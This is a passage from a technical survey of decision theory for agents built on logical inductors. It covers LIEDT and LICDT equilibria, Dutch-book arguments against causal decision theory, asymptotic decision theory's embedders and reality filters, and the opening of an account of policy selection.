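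The left side is LIEDT's estimate and the right side is LICDT's. A problem is *continuous fair* if these limiting utilities also vary continuously with the limiting action probabilities. It is *deterministically fair* if the payoff on round $n$ depends only on the action taken and the probabilities the agent's inductor gives to its actions on that round. Newcomb's problem with an equal-strength predictor meets both conditions, since its payoff is $10p_n - \mathbb{I}(A_n = 1)$.

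Every continuous fair problem has at least one *equilibrium*, a set of action probabilities that the agent has no reason to change. Given any set of action probabilities, the problem assigns each action an expected utility. A best response puts all the probability not reserved for exploration on the action with the highest expected utility, or divides it in any way among those tied for highest. An equilibrium is a best response to itself, and Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists when the expected utilities vary continuously.

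There may be no probability that is a best response to itself if the actions' expected payoffs don't vary continuously with the agent's probabilities. Suppose that Death goes to Damascus whenever the agent's probability of going there is above ½, and to Aleppo otherwise. If the probability is above ½, Aleppo is strictly better, so the best response is to go to Damascus with probability 0. If it is ½ or below, Damascus is strictly better, so the best response is to go there with probability 1.

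In a fair problem, both procedures use the same limiting utilities, so they have the same equilibria, and if either converges, it converges to one of them. But the agent may not reach an equilibrium even if one exists, and there may be more than one. Suppose an agent wants to meet a friend at one of two cafés. The friend goes to the north café with probability $p_n$, the probability that the agent's inductor assigns to the agent going there. A meeting is worth 1, so the agent expects $p_n$ from going north and $1-p_n$ from going south.

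The agent goes whichever way the inductor predicts, north or south, so no trader can profit by betting against the prediction. When $\varepsilon$ is 2 per cent, there are equilibria with $p_n$ at 0.99, 0.01 and ½. The inductor could even predict north on odd days and south on even days forever, in which case the agent's action probabilities would never settle. LIEDT and LICDT recommend the same action for any given forecast, but with different inductors, LIEDT could end up going north while LICDT goes south.

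The agent can also get stuck in a poor equilibrium. If a meeting at the south café were worth 2, an agent whose inductor assigned probability 0.99 to the friend going north would expect 0.99 from going north and 0.02 from going south, so it would keep going north. Exploration wouldn't help, because the friend would rarely be at the south café on the days when the agent explored by going there.

abramdemski proves one theorem comparing LIEDT and LICDT. It applies when each action always yields the same utility, whichever agent takes it, and no two actions yield equal utility. Under these conditions, LIEDT and LICDT converge to the same distribution over actions. Exploration ensures that both eventually learn each action's utility. Once their estimates are off by less than half the smallest difference in utility between two actions, both choose the best action whenever they aren't exploring.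 The theorem, which he calls "fairly boring", covers Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where one-boxing is always worth 9 and two-boxing is always worth 0.

For problems that are both continuous and deterministically fair, he conjectures that if LICDT converges to a mixed strategy with one logical inductor, there is another logical inductor with which LIEDT converges to the same strategy, and vice versa. The inductor has to vary because, as in the café example, it can determine which equilibrium the agent reaches. He suspects that a proof may not be very hard, but he didn't find one.

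### A bet against separate expectations

LICDT gets its causal estimates from conditional probabilities, so it has little room to disagree with LIEDT in a fair problem. A designer could instead give an agent a separate method for estimating what would happen if it took each action. abramdemski argues that these estimates, the agent's *counterfactual expectations*, must still equal its conditional expectations, because otherwise someone can take the agent's money.

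The argument uses a *Dutch book*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* defines as a set of bets that guarantees one side a net loss. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, a conventional causal agent faces Death in Damascus and can make a side bet as part of its choice. The bet costs 1 and pays 3 if the agent survives. The agent's causal probability of surviving is ½, so it values the bet at 1.5 and takes it.

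After the agent acts, but before it sees anything new, the bookmaker offers the agent 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if it survives. The agent now evaluates its action like any other fact, is sure it will die, and accepts. The two payments of 3 cancel, so the agent loses 0.5 whatever happens. Foreseeing the second trade doesn't help, because the bookmaker offers it whether or not the agent made the first bet.

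Diffractor, a commenter, doubted that the bookmaker's strategy would work outside Death in Damascus. Suppose an agent can go left for 0 or right for −10, and loses a further 1,000 if a cosmic ray makes it go right. It almost never chooses to go right, so if it goes right, a ray has probably hit it. Its counterfactual expectation for going right is therefore about −10, but its conditional expectation is near −1,010. To exploit this difference in the same way, the bookmaker has to get the agent to go right, for example by offering a bet that costs 1 and pays 12 if the agent goes right without being hit. But then going right would be the agent's best choice and would no longer be evidence of a ray, so the difference would disappear.

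abramdemski's reply changes the order of the trades. The bookmaker sells the bet before the decision and buys it back during the decision. In the general version, let $c(a)$ be the counterfactual expectation for action $a$ and $e(a)$ the conditional one, and suppose that $c(a)$ is larger. The bookmaker sells a certificate that pays $c(a) - U$ if the agent takes $a$ and nothing otherwise. (A negative amount means that the agent pays.) Before the decision, the agent values the certificate at

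$$P(a)\,\big(c(a) - e(a)\big).$$

In Death in Damascus, let $a$ be going to Damascus. Then $c(a)$ is ½, $e(a)$ is 0 and $P(a)$ is ½, so the certificate seems to be worth 0.25, and the agent buys it for 0.2. While the agent is deciding where to go, the bookmaker offers to buy it back for 0.1. When the agent considers going to Damascus, it uses its counterfactual expectation of ½, so the certificate looks worth ½ − ½ = 0. When it considers going to Aleppo, the certificate also looks worthless, because it would lapse. Selling looks better either way, so the agent sells, for a net loss of 0.1. If $e(a)$ is larger than $c(a)$, the bookmaker reverses the sign of the payment.

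The bookmaker needs to know only the agent's two expectations and the probability of the action, not which action the agent will take. The agent knows all three of these numbers too, and it learns nothing between the trades that could justify reversing the first one. Relevant new information would sometimes make the certificate worth keeping, but this agent sells it whichever action it is about to take.

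### What the bookmaker needs

The argument applies only to actions with a probability above zero. A causal agent that is certain it will two-box gives one-boxing zero probability, so a certificate on one-boxing is worthless to it, and it can keep its own view of what one-boxing would bring. A low probability gives partial protection, because the most the bookmaker can charge is proportional to $P(a)$. In the cosmic-ray example, where a ray strikes once in a million decisions, abramdemski's trades cost the agent 0.9 millionths of a unit. Any sure loss counts against an agent in the classical argument, but the logical induction criterion allows small losses if their total stays bounded.

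Exploration disrupts the second trade, even though it seems to supply the missing probability. Another commenter pointed out that an agent that takes an action only because exploration forces it to can't choose whether to take it with or without the certificate. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, a conventional causal agent might one-box only when exploring, on 1 per cent of rounds. It then believes that the box is full with probability 0.01, so its counterfactual expectation for one-boxing is −0.9, while its conditional expectation is 9. The certificate pays the difference of 9.9 if the agent one-boxes, and the agent values it at 0.099.

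Suppose the agent buys the certificate for 0.02 on every round and sells it back for 0.01 whenever it deliberates. It then loses 0.01 on 99 rounds out of 100. On the remaining round, exploration overrides its decision to sell, and it gains 9.88. The bookmaker loses about 0.09 per round on average.

abramdemski replies that causal decision theory is supposed to advise all agents, including those that explore, and that its advice here is still to make the losing trade. That may count against the theory as a standard of rationality. But it concedes that a bookmaker can't reliably take money from an agent that explores in this way.

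The trades must also leave the agent's action probabilities unchanged. Schwarz raises a similar issue for Dutch books in general. A Dutch book works directly only against beliefs that don't shift when the agent buys or sells a bet, and extending the conclusion to other beliefs requires an extra premise. Beliefs about one's own actions are obvious candidates for shifting. abramdemski suggests making the bets too small to matter, which works unless two actions are exactly tied. The two actions are tied in Death in Damascus, so there he has to rely on the certificate looking worthless during the decision and therefore favouring neither city.

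### Losing money on two boxes

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) uses a simpler case that needs no special certificates. In the *Adversarial Offer*, a buyer may buy one of two boxes for $1 or buy neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time.

The seller filled at least one box, so whatever the buyer believes about the prediction, they must think at least one box is at least 50 per cent likely to contain money. That box has a causal expected value of at least 1.50 dollars, which is more than its price of 1 dollar, so causal decision theory recommends buying it. But a box that the buyer takes is full only 25 per cent of the time, so it is worth 75 cents on average and the buyer loses an average of 25 cents.

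To turn this into a certain loss, the seller, who made her prediction on Sunday, offers on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he would otherwise buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose 25 cents on it, so he pays. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers.

The seller needs only a slight advantage over chance, though a causal decision theorist might object that nobody could predict the buyer well enough. If she is right 51 per cent of the time, she can put 2.02 dollars in the boxes. The buyer then values one of them at 1.01 dollars or more, while the seller expects to pay out about 99 cents. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly.

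Ratifiability doesn't help the buyer by itself, because none of his three options is ratifiable without randomization. If he were sure he would buy one box, the other would look better, and if he were sure he would refuse, either box would look worth buying. Choosing with an unpredictable coin would give him a ratifiable option, and he would make money on average. But the seller can leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will use a coin, and then he again has no ratifiable option.

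Another reply is that agents following any of the main theories sometimes reject their own earlier plans. Before the prediction in Newcomb's problem, a causal agent would pay to commit to one-boxing, but afterwards it two-boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this change reasonable, because the agent loses its influence over the box when the predictor makes the prediction. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer's view changes only because he treats his present choice differently from his future ones.

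Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the Adversarial Offer a devastating counterexample to orthodox causal decision theory, but not to every theory that two-boxes. For example, a buyer could use several probability distributions instead of one and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. He would then buy neither box in the Adversarial Offer, since each might well be empty, but would still two-box in Newcomb's problem.

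LICDT avoids the loss without such a change if the seller predicts exploratory steps as accurately as other steps. It learns from those exploratory steps that buying either box loses 25 cents on average, and it then buys only when it explores. If the seller only consults LICDT's own inductor, LICDT can buy the two boxes equally often and find money half the time, for an average profit of 50 cents.

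### Agreement has to be learned

The Dutch book shows only that counterfactual expectations should match those calculated from conditional probabilities, not that an agent should calculate them that way. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, abramdemski wants the two to agree in real situations but be calculated separately, partly because an agent that uses conditional probabilities directly fails at Troll Bridge. He had not worked out a system that does this, and a minimal set of rules for counterfactuals may not be enough.

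The difficulty appears when an inductor's traders bet directly on counterfactual claims in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is perfect, the small box contains 1, and the large box contains either 10 or nothing. One group of traders holds that the large box's contents don't depend on the choice, so two-boxing would always bring 1 more than one-boxing. Another group holds that one-boxing would bring 10 and two-boxing 1. The second group correctly predicts the result of whichever action the agent takes.

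But the second group may never make a profit. Suppose the agent one-boxes and receives 10. The claim about one-boxing is settled, but the claim about what two-boxing would have paid stays on the market. If the first group still holds most of the money, the price of that claim moves to 11, because that group reasons that the large box was full and the agent left 1 behind. No later observation corrects this price, so money bet on two-boxing being worth 1 is probably lost for good. abramdemski says this analysis still needs checking.

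LIEDT and LICDT use conditional contracts instead, so the second group would get its money back for the action not taken and win on the action taken. These contracts let a rich trader keep an agent choosing the 5 dollars, but they also let an agent that explores learn that one-boxing earns more than two-boxing against a perfect predictor.

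## Asymptotic decision theory and its choice among environment models

LIEDT and LICDT explore because otherwise nothing would settle bets about the actions they don't normally take. *Asymptotic decision theory* (ADT), developed in late 2016, some months after LIEDT, does not explore. It treats the result of an untaken action as the output of a program, which the inductor can learn about like any other computation.

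Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* describes a simpler proposal, which tries to get an estimate for every action by changing what the traders see. ("Garrabrant inductor" is an early name for a logical inductor.) Each trader receives a possible action and bets on what the world would be like if the agent took it. Before choosing, the agent recomputes what earlier, smaller agents did and what the traders predicted for each action those agents could have taken. Traders gain or lose money only on their predictions for the actions those agents took. The agent then uses the traders' current bets to build a separate set of prices for each action it is considering.

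These prices are reliable for actions the agent takes. But if the agent always takes 5 dollars, a trader can make absurd predictions about taking 10 dollars and lose nothing. Benson-Tilsen thinks the scheme probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals and offers it only as a natural baseline.

### How the agent chooses a model

An *embedder* is a candidate model of the environment with a slot for an agent. Given a strategy, such as "always take one box", it returns a utility between 0 and 1, and it may use random numbers to do so. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, a forum post from September 2018, gives the agent a finite list of embedders, a finite list of strategies, and a tolerance $\delta_n$ that shrinks to zero. On round $n$ the agent does the following:

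1. For each embedder $F$, it selects the strategy $s_F$ with the highest expected utility $\mathbb{E}_n(F_n(s))$.
2. It gives $F$ a score based on the gap $|\mathbb{E}_n(F_n(A_n)) - \mathbb{E}_n(U_n)|$, where $A_n$ is the agent's own action. The score is 1 if there is no gap and falls to 0 as the gap grows to $\delta_n$.
3. It multiplies this score by $\mathbb{E}_n(F_n(s_F))$, the utility that $F$ promises to an agent that optimizes for $F$, and picks the embedder with the highest product.
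4. It does whatever that embedder's $s_F$ does.

The second step is the *reality filter*, which substitutes the agent into each embedder and checks that the result agrees with the inductor's expectation of the agent's real utility. The third step is optimistic because the agent picks the embedder with the highest predicted utility among those that pass.

The inductor needs prompt feedback for this to work, so an interval containing the true value of $U_n$ must reach the deductive list by the next day. The write-up proves that if the environment works by running some embedder on the agent, with fresh random numbers each round, that embedder's gap tends to zero. If it didn't, a trader could repeatedly buy whichever of the two quantities was cheaper and sell the other. Over many small trades the randomness would average out, and the trader's profits would grow without limit.

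An invented version of five-and-ten shows the steps working together. Suppose the agent has three embedders, with payoffs in dollars for ease of reading:

| Embedder | Taking 5 brings | Taking 10 brings |
|---|---|---|
| True | 5 | 10 |
| Pessimistic | 5 | 0 |
| Overoptimistic | 20 | 10 |

An agent that always took 5 would never see evidence against the pessimistic embedder. This doesn't matter, because the true embedder also passes the filter, and it returns 10 for its best strategy while the pessimistic one returns only 5. A rich trader can't suppress the estimate of 10 either. The deductive process proves that the true embedder returns 10 for the strategy of always taking 10, since this is a fact about a program and doesn't depend on what the agent does, so anyone who bets against it loses money.

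The overoptimistic embedder predicts 20 for taking 5, so the agent tries taking 5 and receives only 5. The inductor learns this, the gap widens, and the embedder fails the filter. Once the agent is reliably taking 10, the embedder passes again because its prediction for taking 10 is correct, and the agent may then try 5 again. If the inductor assigns probability $q$ to taking 5, the embedder's gap is $15q$. Its score multiplied by 20 is above 10 only while $q$ is below $\delta_n/30$, so the agent takes 5 at a rate of about $\delta_n/30$. This rate vanishes as the tolerance shrinks, whereas LIEDT's exploration rate stays at $\varepsilon$.

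### One-boxing in Agent Simulates Predictor

ADT's main success is in Agent Simulates Predictor, the version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can compute the prediction before it chooses. The write-up models the payoff as $1,000 if the agent takes both boxes, plus $1,000,000 times the inductor's probability that the agent takes only one.

LIEDT treats that probability as a fixed number and takes both boxes. The true embedder instead substitutes a strategy everywhere the agent appears, including in the prediction. If the strategy is "always take one box", the predictor expects one-boxing and the embedder returns 1,000,000. If it is "always take both", the embedder returns 1,000. An agent that learns to use this embedder one-boxes every time. It does not need exploratory steps to discover that the prediction depends on its policy, because the embedder already includes that dependence.

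The write-up claims, with 90 per cent probability, the same advantage in XOR blackmail and in *Parfit's hitchhiker*, in which a driver rescues someone from the desert only if the driver predicts that the person will pay afterwards. It gives no derivation for either, but the reasoning for XOR blackmail is easy to reconstruct. If an embedder substitutes the strategy into the blackmailer's simulation, then with the payoffs used earlier, "always refuse" loses 0.02 on average and "always pay" loses 1.01. These averages cover all rounds, including those in which no letter arrives. The write-up's definitions include no observations, so they don't determine what happens if the agent evaluates its strategies only after adding the letter to its beliefs.

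ADT doesn't pay in counterfactual mugging, where an agent that has already learned it lost a coin toss must decide whether to hand over money for the sake of what it would have won. ADT compares strategies using the inductor's current beliefs, which by then include the result of the toss.

The success in Agent Simulates Predictor also depends on which embedders are on the list. Suppose the agent has a second embedder that substitutes the strategy only for the agent's own choice and leaves the prediction as it is. Both embedders agree with reality when the agent itself is substituted, so both pass the filter. If the inductor's probability of one-boxing is $p$, the second embedder gives an expected payoff of $1{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000p$ for taking both boxes. This exceeds the true embedder's payoff of 1,000,000 when $p$ is above 0.999. The agent therefore two-boxes above that point and one-boxes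 below it, so $p$ settles at 0.999. The second embedder costs the agent only about 1,000 dollars out of a million. This calculation isn't in the literature, but it uses only the rules above.

### Infinite lists and sequences of choices

Optimism works badly with infinitely many embedders. Suppose that a button gives the agent an electric shock every time it is pressed. One embedder predicts a reward on every press, another predicts one shock and then rewards forever, a third predicts two shocks and then rewards, and so on. However many shocks the agent has received, some embedder consistent with them all predicts a reward on the next press, so the agent never stops pressing. Penalizing complicated embedders, as learning algorithms do when they face infinitely many slot machines, might prevent this, but the write-up contains no such rule.

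ADT also optimizes each choice separately, so it has no natural way to accept a loss in one round for the sake of what that loss makes possible in the next. An agent in a general environment would need to be able to do this.

### The game of chicken

ADT received little attention for some time because researchers thought it would crash when playing against itself in the *game of chicken*. In this game, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. A driver who swerves gets 0.8, and a driver who goes straight gets 1 if the other swerves. If both go straight, they crash and each gets 0.

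*Where does ADT Go Wrong?* sets out the objection using three embedders for a game between two ADT agents. The *copy* embedder substitutes a strategy for both drivers. The *delusion* embedder substitutes it for one driver, while the other is an ADT agent that believes it faces ADT regardless of what it actually faces. In the *spoofer* embedder, the other driver is an ADT agent that believes it faces the substituted strategy.

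All three embedders describe the real game correctly when one substitutes ADT, so by the original argument they all pass the reality filter. The spoofer predicts the highest payoff, 1 for going straight, because an ADT driver that believed its opponent always went straight would learn to swerve. Both agents adopt this embedder, so each acts as if it moves first and the other will adapt, and both go straight and crash.

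The post attributes the problem to the filter, which substitutes the agent into the embedder when it should substitute the strategy that the agent ends up choosing. The spoofer would fail this stricter check because it gives a higher payoff for going straight than the agent can really get. A commenter proposed requiring the values of the chosen strategy, the agent itself and reality to agree, though he wasn't sure this was enough.

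The September 2018 write-up rebuts the objection by supposing that ADT did converge to going straight. ADT would then keep crashing and getting 0. With this agent substituted in, the spoofer contains an opponent that sees a driver who always goes straight. That opponent swerves, so the spoofer predicts a utility of 1. ADT would reject the spoofer because this prediction differs from the actual utility of 0. The copy and delusion embedders would remain, and both advise swerving, which contradicts the supposition. The write-up attributes the objection to using one name for two agents. The opponent inside the spoofer considers a single embedder, while the real opponent considers all three.

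The rebuttal assumes that embedders respond only to what the substituted agent does. If the spoofer could also distinguish ADT from a program that always goes straight, even when ADT always goes straight too, it could correctly predict a crash for ADT while assigning a win to the other program, and still pass the filter. The original paper on ADT excluded such embedders with a continuity condition, which requires that agents whose behaviour becomes nearly identical also get nearly identical utilities. The paper's other conditions were so strict that they excluded most games, including the task of predicting a sequence of bits.

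Even without the spoofer, ADT does poorly in this game. The write-up works through a version with only the copy and delusion embedders and three strategies: swerve, go straight, or use a random number generator to swerve 90 per cent of the time. In the copy embedder, two drivers who each swerve with probability $x$ get

$$0.8x + (1-x)x = 1.8x - x^2,$$

which is highest at $x = 0.9$, where it equals 0.81. The copy embedder therefore recommends the random strategy.

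If the agent predictably used the copy embedder, its opponent would swerve 90 per cent of the time. The delusion embedder would then give going straight an expected payoff of 0.9, and the agent would switch to it. But the agent can't predictably use the delusion embedder either. It would go straight if the opponent swerved more than 80 per cent of the time and swerve if the opponent did so less often, so the frequency of swerving would settle at 80 per cent. The delusion embedder would then give an expected payoff of only 0.8, and the agent would switch back to the copy embedder, which gives 0.81.

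The agent must therefore be unpredictable, with an expected utility of 0.81 in both embedders. Going straight is worth 0.81 in the delusion embedder when the opponent swerves 81 per cent of the time. This happens if the opponent uses the copy embedder on 90 per cent of rounds and swerves on 90 per cent of those. On the other 10 per cent of rounds, both drivers use the delusion embedder, go straight and crash. The average utility is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, less than the agent would get by always swerving. The author is only moderately sure that this is the only stable outcome.

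### The Evil problem

In chicken the agent goes wrong by choosing a bad embedder. Even with a true embedder, it can go wrong when it picks a strategy. The write-up illustrates this with the *Evil problem*, which it credits to the forum user drnickbone. An agent can take one of two boxes. Omega, a reliable predictor, has predicted which box a particular decision theory would choose and has put 1,000 dollars in the other. One of the boxes is shiny, and the agent values the shininess at 10 dollars.

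The problem seems fair because an agent's payoff depends only on which box it takes, not on why it takes it. But an agent using the targeted theory always finds its box empty, while an agent using another theory can work out where the money is and take it.

Suppose that Omega targets the procedure ADT uses to pick a strategy within an embedder, and let $s$ be the probability that this procedure takes the shiny box. The blank box contains the money with probability $s$, so it is worth $1000s$ dollars. The shiny box contains it with probability $1-s$ and is worth $10 + 1000(1-s)$. If either looked better, the procedure would take it more often and Omega would move the money to the other. The procedure settles where they are equal:

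$$1000s = 10 + 1000(1-s), \qquad s = 0.505.$$

Both boxes then appear to be worth 505 dollars. But the box that the procedure takes never contains the money, so it earns only the value of the shiny box on the 50.5 per cent of rounds when it takes that one. That is an average of 5.05 dollars. The simple strategy of always taking the blank box earns 505. (The write-up prints 502.5 dollars for the apparent values and 5.025 for the earnings. These come from a probability of 50.25 per cent, at which the shiny box would still be worth 5 dollars more than the blank one.)

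Experience doesn't correct the procedure, because after each round ADT can compute what the other box held and finds that it did hold 1,000 dollars. ADT didn't have to explore because it could check what the action not taken would have yielded, but here that check misleads it. LIEDT would do better against an Omega that targeted LIEDT and foresaw its exploratory steps. It would learn that taking the shiny box yields 10 dollars and taking the blank one yields nothing, so it would take the shiny box.

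The original paper on ADT contained a theorem that the selection procedure does at least as well in the long run as every strategy on its list. The write-up offers the Evil problem as a counterexample, but its author later agreed, in the comments, that it doesn't work against the paper's version of ADT. The paper's argument concerns the limit of the agent's behaviour as a tolerance shrinks to zero. There may be no program that computes this limit, so an embedder can't contain an Omega that predicts it.

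A harmless matching game refutes the theorem. An agent gets 1 if it makes the same move as its opponent, who uses the same probabilities as the agent. "Always left" and "always right" both earn 1. But the paper's procedure mixes equally good strategies, so the agent and its opponent each play either strategy with probability ½ and match only half the time. The error in the proof is the inference that the two strategies behave alike because they have equal expected utility.

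### Environments without regret

If somebody can design a problem to punish any given decision theory, a claim of optimality needs to exclude such problems. The write-up's author suggests a condition called *regret-free*. An embedder $F$ is regret-free if, for every embedder $G$,

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\big[\mathbb{E}_n(F_n(s_F)) - \mathbb{E}_n(F_n(s_G))\big] \ge 0.$$

An agent that optimizes for $F$ then never expects, in the limit, that it would have done better by optimizing for some other world. The condition also implies that the agent expects to do at least as well as each fixed strategy on its list, because $G$ could be a world that rewards exactly that strategy.

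The Evil problem fails the condition because an agent that wrongly believed blank boxes always pay would earn 505 dollars instead of 5.05. If Omega instead predicts whichever agent is choosing, rather than one particular theory, every agent gets 0 or 10 dollars, and always taking the shiny box is best. This embedder is regret-free, and it predicts the targeted agent's results as accurately as the original did.

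The condition isn't a satisfactory definition of fairness, as its author concedes. An environment can satisfy it while singling out some other decision theory for punishment. Defining regret separately for each agent instead would make some games that seem fair count as unfair to simple agents.

The author conjectured that if every embedder on the list is regret-free, ADT has *sublinear regret* relative to an agent that optimizes for any one embedder that keeps passing the reality filter. This means that ADT's total shortfall grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average shortfall per round goes to zero. An attempted proof worked when the expected payoff under one false embedder was clearly higher than under the true one, because a trader could then profit from the difference. It failed when several embedders had about the same expected payoff, because the trader then had to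 use contracts conditional on which embedder the agent would pick, and these might have different prices from the unconditional ones.

### A second filter

A month later, *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) reported that chicken is a counterexample to the conjecture for this form of ADT, and proved a version of the conjecture for a modified form. In chicken, the delusion embedder gives an estimated utility of 0.81 for going straight. But whenever the agent uses this embedder, its opponent uses it too and they crash, so the expected utility given that the agent uses it is about 0. The first estimate is causal, because it treats the opponent's move as unaffected by the agent's choice, while the second is evidential. The modified agent requires the two estimates to agree.

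It can't simply replace the promise with the conditional expectation, because a rich trader could then keep it from ever trying an embedder, as in five-and-ten. The new filter therefore multiplies the difference by the probability that the agent uses the embedder. In the notation above, $F$ passes if

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\text{uses } F)\,\big|\mathbb{E}_n(F_n(s_F)) - \mathbb{E}_n(F_n(A_n)\mid \text{uses } F)\big| < \delta_n.$$

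When the probability that the agent uses an embedder is close to zero, even a badly wrong conditional expectation can't exclude it. The agent then relies on the embedder's predicted utility and may try it. If the agent uses an embedder often, the prediction has to match the evidence. In the stable outcome for chicken, the delusion embedder's figure is 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081, so it fails once $\delta_n$ drops below that. The copy embedder passes because both drivers use it at the same time and do get 0.81.

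The modified agent also has a stricter reality filter. The old one compared an embedder with reality only on average. The new one compares them separately for each embedder $G$ that the agent might use:

$$\sum_G \mathbb{P}_n(\text{uses } G)\,\big|\mathbb{E}_n(F_n(A_n)\mid \text{uses } G) - \mathbb{E}_n(U_n\mid \text{uses } G)\big| < \delta_n.$$

The theorem concerns an agent whose finite list contains a "true" embedder $F$, and it makes four assumptions:

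- The inductor learns the agent's utility, meaning that the average difference between $\mathbb{E}_n(U_n)$ and $U_n$ goes to zero.
- It learns in the same sense how well an agent that optimizes for $F$ would do in $F$.
- $F$ passes the stricter reality filter in the limit.
- $F$ passes the filter that equates the causal and evidential estimates.

The agent then has sublinear regret compared with one that optimizes for $F$ from the start.

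To see why, consider an embedder that the modified agent uses with more than negligible probability. If it clearly failed a filter, its score would be zero and the agent would pick $F$ instead. A trader could then profit by betting that the agent won't use it, so the inductor can give such an embedder more than negligible probability only finitely often. If the embedder passes both filters, the utility it predicts is close to what the agent really gets when using it. This prediction is at least as high as $F$'s, apart from small errors, because the agent prefers the embedder to $F$. Averaged over all the embedders in use, the agent's expected utility therefore can't keep falling clearly below what $F$ predicts.

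The argument depends heavily on its assumptions. The assumption about how well an agent would do by optimizing for $F$ can fail if the results come in clusters and the inductor rarely observes them. The assumption about learning utility is more plausible because feedback on utility is prompt, but the available derivation works only for a modified inductor that gives each trader the value of its own worst possible losses.

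The last assumption fails for some embedders that describe the environment correctly. The original Evil problem is one, since its predicted payoff is far higher than what the agent ever gets from the box it takes. But in the known examples, there is also an equally accurate embedder in which the agent's choice influences its opponent, and this embedder satisfies the assumption. For the Evil problem, it is the version in which Omega predicts whichever agent is choosing. Using this version, ADT would take the shiny box and earn 10 dollars.

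The author wanted to extend the theorem to a list that grows until it includes every well-behaved computable environment. The tolerance $\delta_n$ would then have to shrink faster than the list grew, or many small errors could add up to a large one. If the agent added one embedder per round, $\delta_n$ would have to shrink faster than $1/n$. But if it shrank too fast, even the true embedder would fail. The true embedder's gap tends to zero, but nobody has shown how quickly, and the author suspects that the rate might be too slow for any program to bound.

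### The return to LIEDT

In a comment on *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, abramdemski wrote that he knew of no example in which the repaired agent does better than a plain logical-inductor agent such as LIEDT. The inductor's own expected utilities for each action can serve as an embedder, which always passes both filters because they check embedders against those same estimates. Any other embedder must match the estimates for the action it recommends, at least if the agent uses it often, so it can differ only on the other actions. The utility it predicts for its recommended action therefore can't exceed what LIEDT already expects from its own best action.

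He also questioned measuring success by regret relative to an agent that optimizes for the true embedder. This regret matters only if that agent does well, and in Newcomb's problem that agent takes both boxes when the predictor can't foresee exploration. He thought a comparison with other agents in general, as in the original work on ADT, would be more relevant.

The repair can make the agent do worse in Agent Simulates Predictor. With only the old filter and the two embedders described earlier, the agent one-boxed 99.9 per cent of the time. The new filters remove the embedder that predicts 1,000,000 dollars for one-boxing whenever the agent uses it at a noticeable rate $p$. The real payoff on those rounds is only $1{,}000{,}000p$, because the agent's choice doesn't change the prediction. The embedder that holds the prediction fixed always passes, and if $p$ came close to 1 it would predict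 1,000 dollars more for taking both boxes. By this informal calculation, which is not in the literature, $p$ falls towards zero along with $\delta_n$, and the agent ends up with about 1,000 dollars a round. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* raised this possibility before either 2018 post appeared. It suggested that ADT may solve Agent Simulates Predictor only because it expects the rewards of any agent whose strategy it copies, and that a stricter reality check might just turn it into something like LIEDT.

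## Policy selection by an early state of the inductor

LIEDT, LICDT and asymptotic decision theory all judge their options by the inductor's latest beliefs, which include whatever the agent has learned about its situation by the time it acts. An agent using them therefore can't act for the sake of a case it has ruled out, even when a predictor would have paid it well for being willing to. This is Garrabrant's second obstacle for agents built on logical inductors.

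### Paying for a coin toss already lost

In *counterfactual mugging*, Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent 1,000 dollars, but only when Omega predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. Before the toss, an agent that would pay expects to gain ½ × 1,000 − ½ × 100 = 450 dollars, and an agent that would refuse expects nothing. Once the agent has seen tails, it would only lose 100 dollars by paying, so LIEDT refuses.

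Omega can also use a *logical coin*, such as a distant digit of π, with even as tails and odd as heads. The agent learns the result by calculating the digit. An updateless agent facing an ordinary coin decides using its prior, which gives each side a probability of ½. For a logical coin, it needs beliefs that are uncertain whether the digit is even or odd but sensible about everything else, including what Omega will do.

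Garrabrant's formal version adds a random bit $b_n$, either 0 or 1, to the earlier choice between 5 and 10. The agent's inductor knows the bit by day $n$. The predictor uses a different inductor, $\mathbb{Q}$, which is far more powerful but receives the bits much later, so it still considers both values equally likely. It also forecasts perfectly what the agent would do if given a false value of the bit. The utility is

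$$U_n = \frac{A_n + 100\,b_n\,\mathbb{Q}_n(A_n = 5 \mid b_n = 0)}{1000}.$$

If the bit is 1, the reward depends on what the agent would have done if the bit had been 0, and its present action doesn't affect that. If the bit is 0, there is no reward. The agent therefore takes 10 in both cases and gets 0.010. An agent that took 5 when the bit was 0 and 10 when it was 1 would get 0.005 half the time and 0.110 the other half, for an average of 0.0575.

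The agent would do better if it didn't know the bit. Taking 5 would then be worth 0.055 on average and taking 10 would be worth 0.010. Since this predictor foresees exploratory steps, the agent would learn the difference and take 5. (Garrabrant's post prints 10 at this point, but its payoffs favour 5.)

Garrabrant compares the problem to keeping a secret. If people refuse to answer a question only when they have something to hide, refusing reveals that they are hiding something. To keep the secret, they must also refuse when they have nothing to hide, and accept the social consequences. Poker players have the same reason to play some weak hands as if they were strong.

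A Bayesian agent could solve the problem by choosing a policy with its prior. A logical inductor has no such prior, because its later prices come from traders winning and losing money rather than from conditioning its first prices on evidence. One attempt to supply a prior used a variant called the *universal inductor*. The attempt failed because the resulting agent was updateless only about which logical theory was true, not about the results of computations.

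### Choosing the rule first

Soares and Fallenstein had already discussed choosing policies instead of actions as a general idea in 2015. In December 2017, abramdemski proposed a way to do it with a logical inductor, which was to let an early state of the inductor stand in for the missing prior. The design needs a function $f(n)$ that grows much more slowly than $n$, such as $\log n$, and a finite list $\Pi_n$ of policies. Each policy is a program that takes the inductor's prices and returns an action. On round $n$ the agent does the following:

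1. It runs the inductor to day $m = f(n)$.
2. It picks the policy with the highest expected utility according to that early state or, on an exploratory round, a policy at random from the list.
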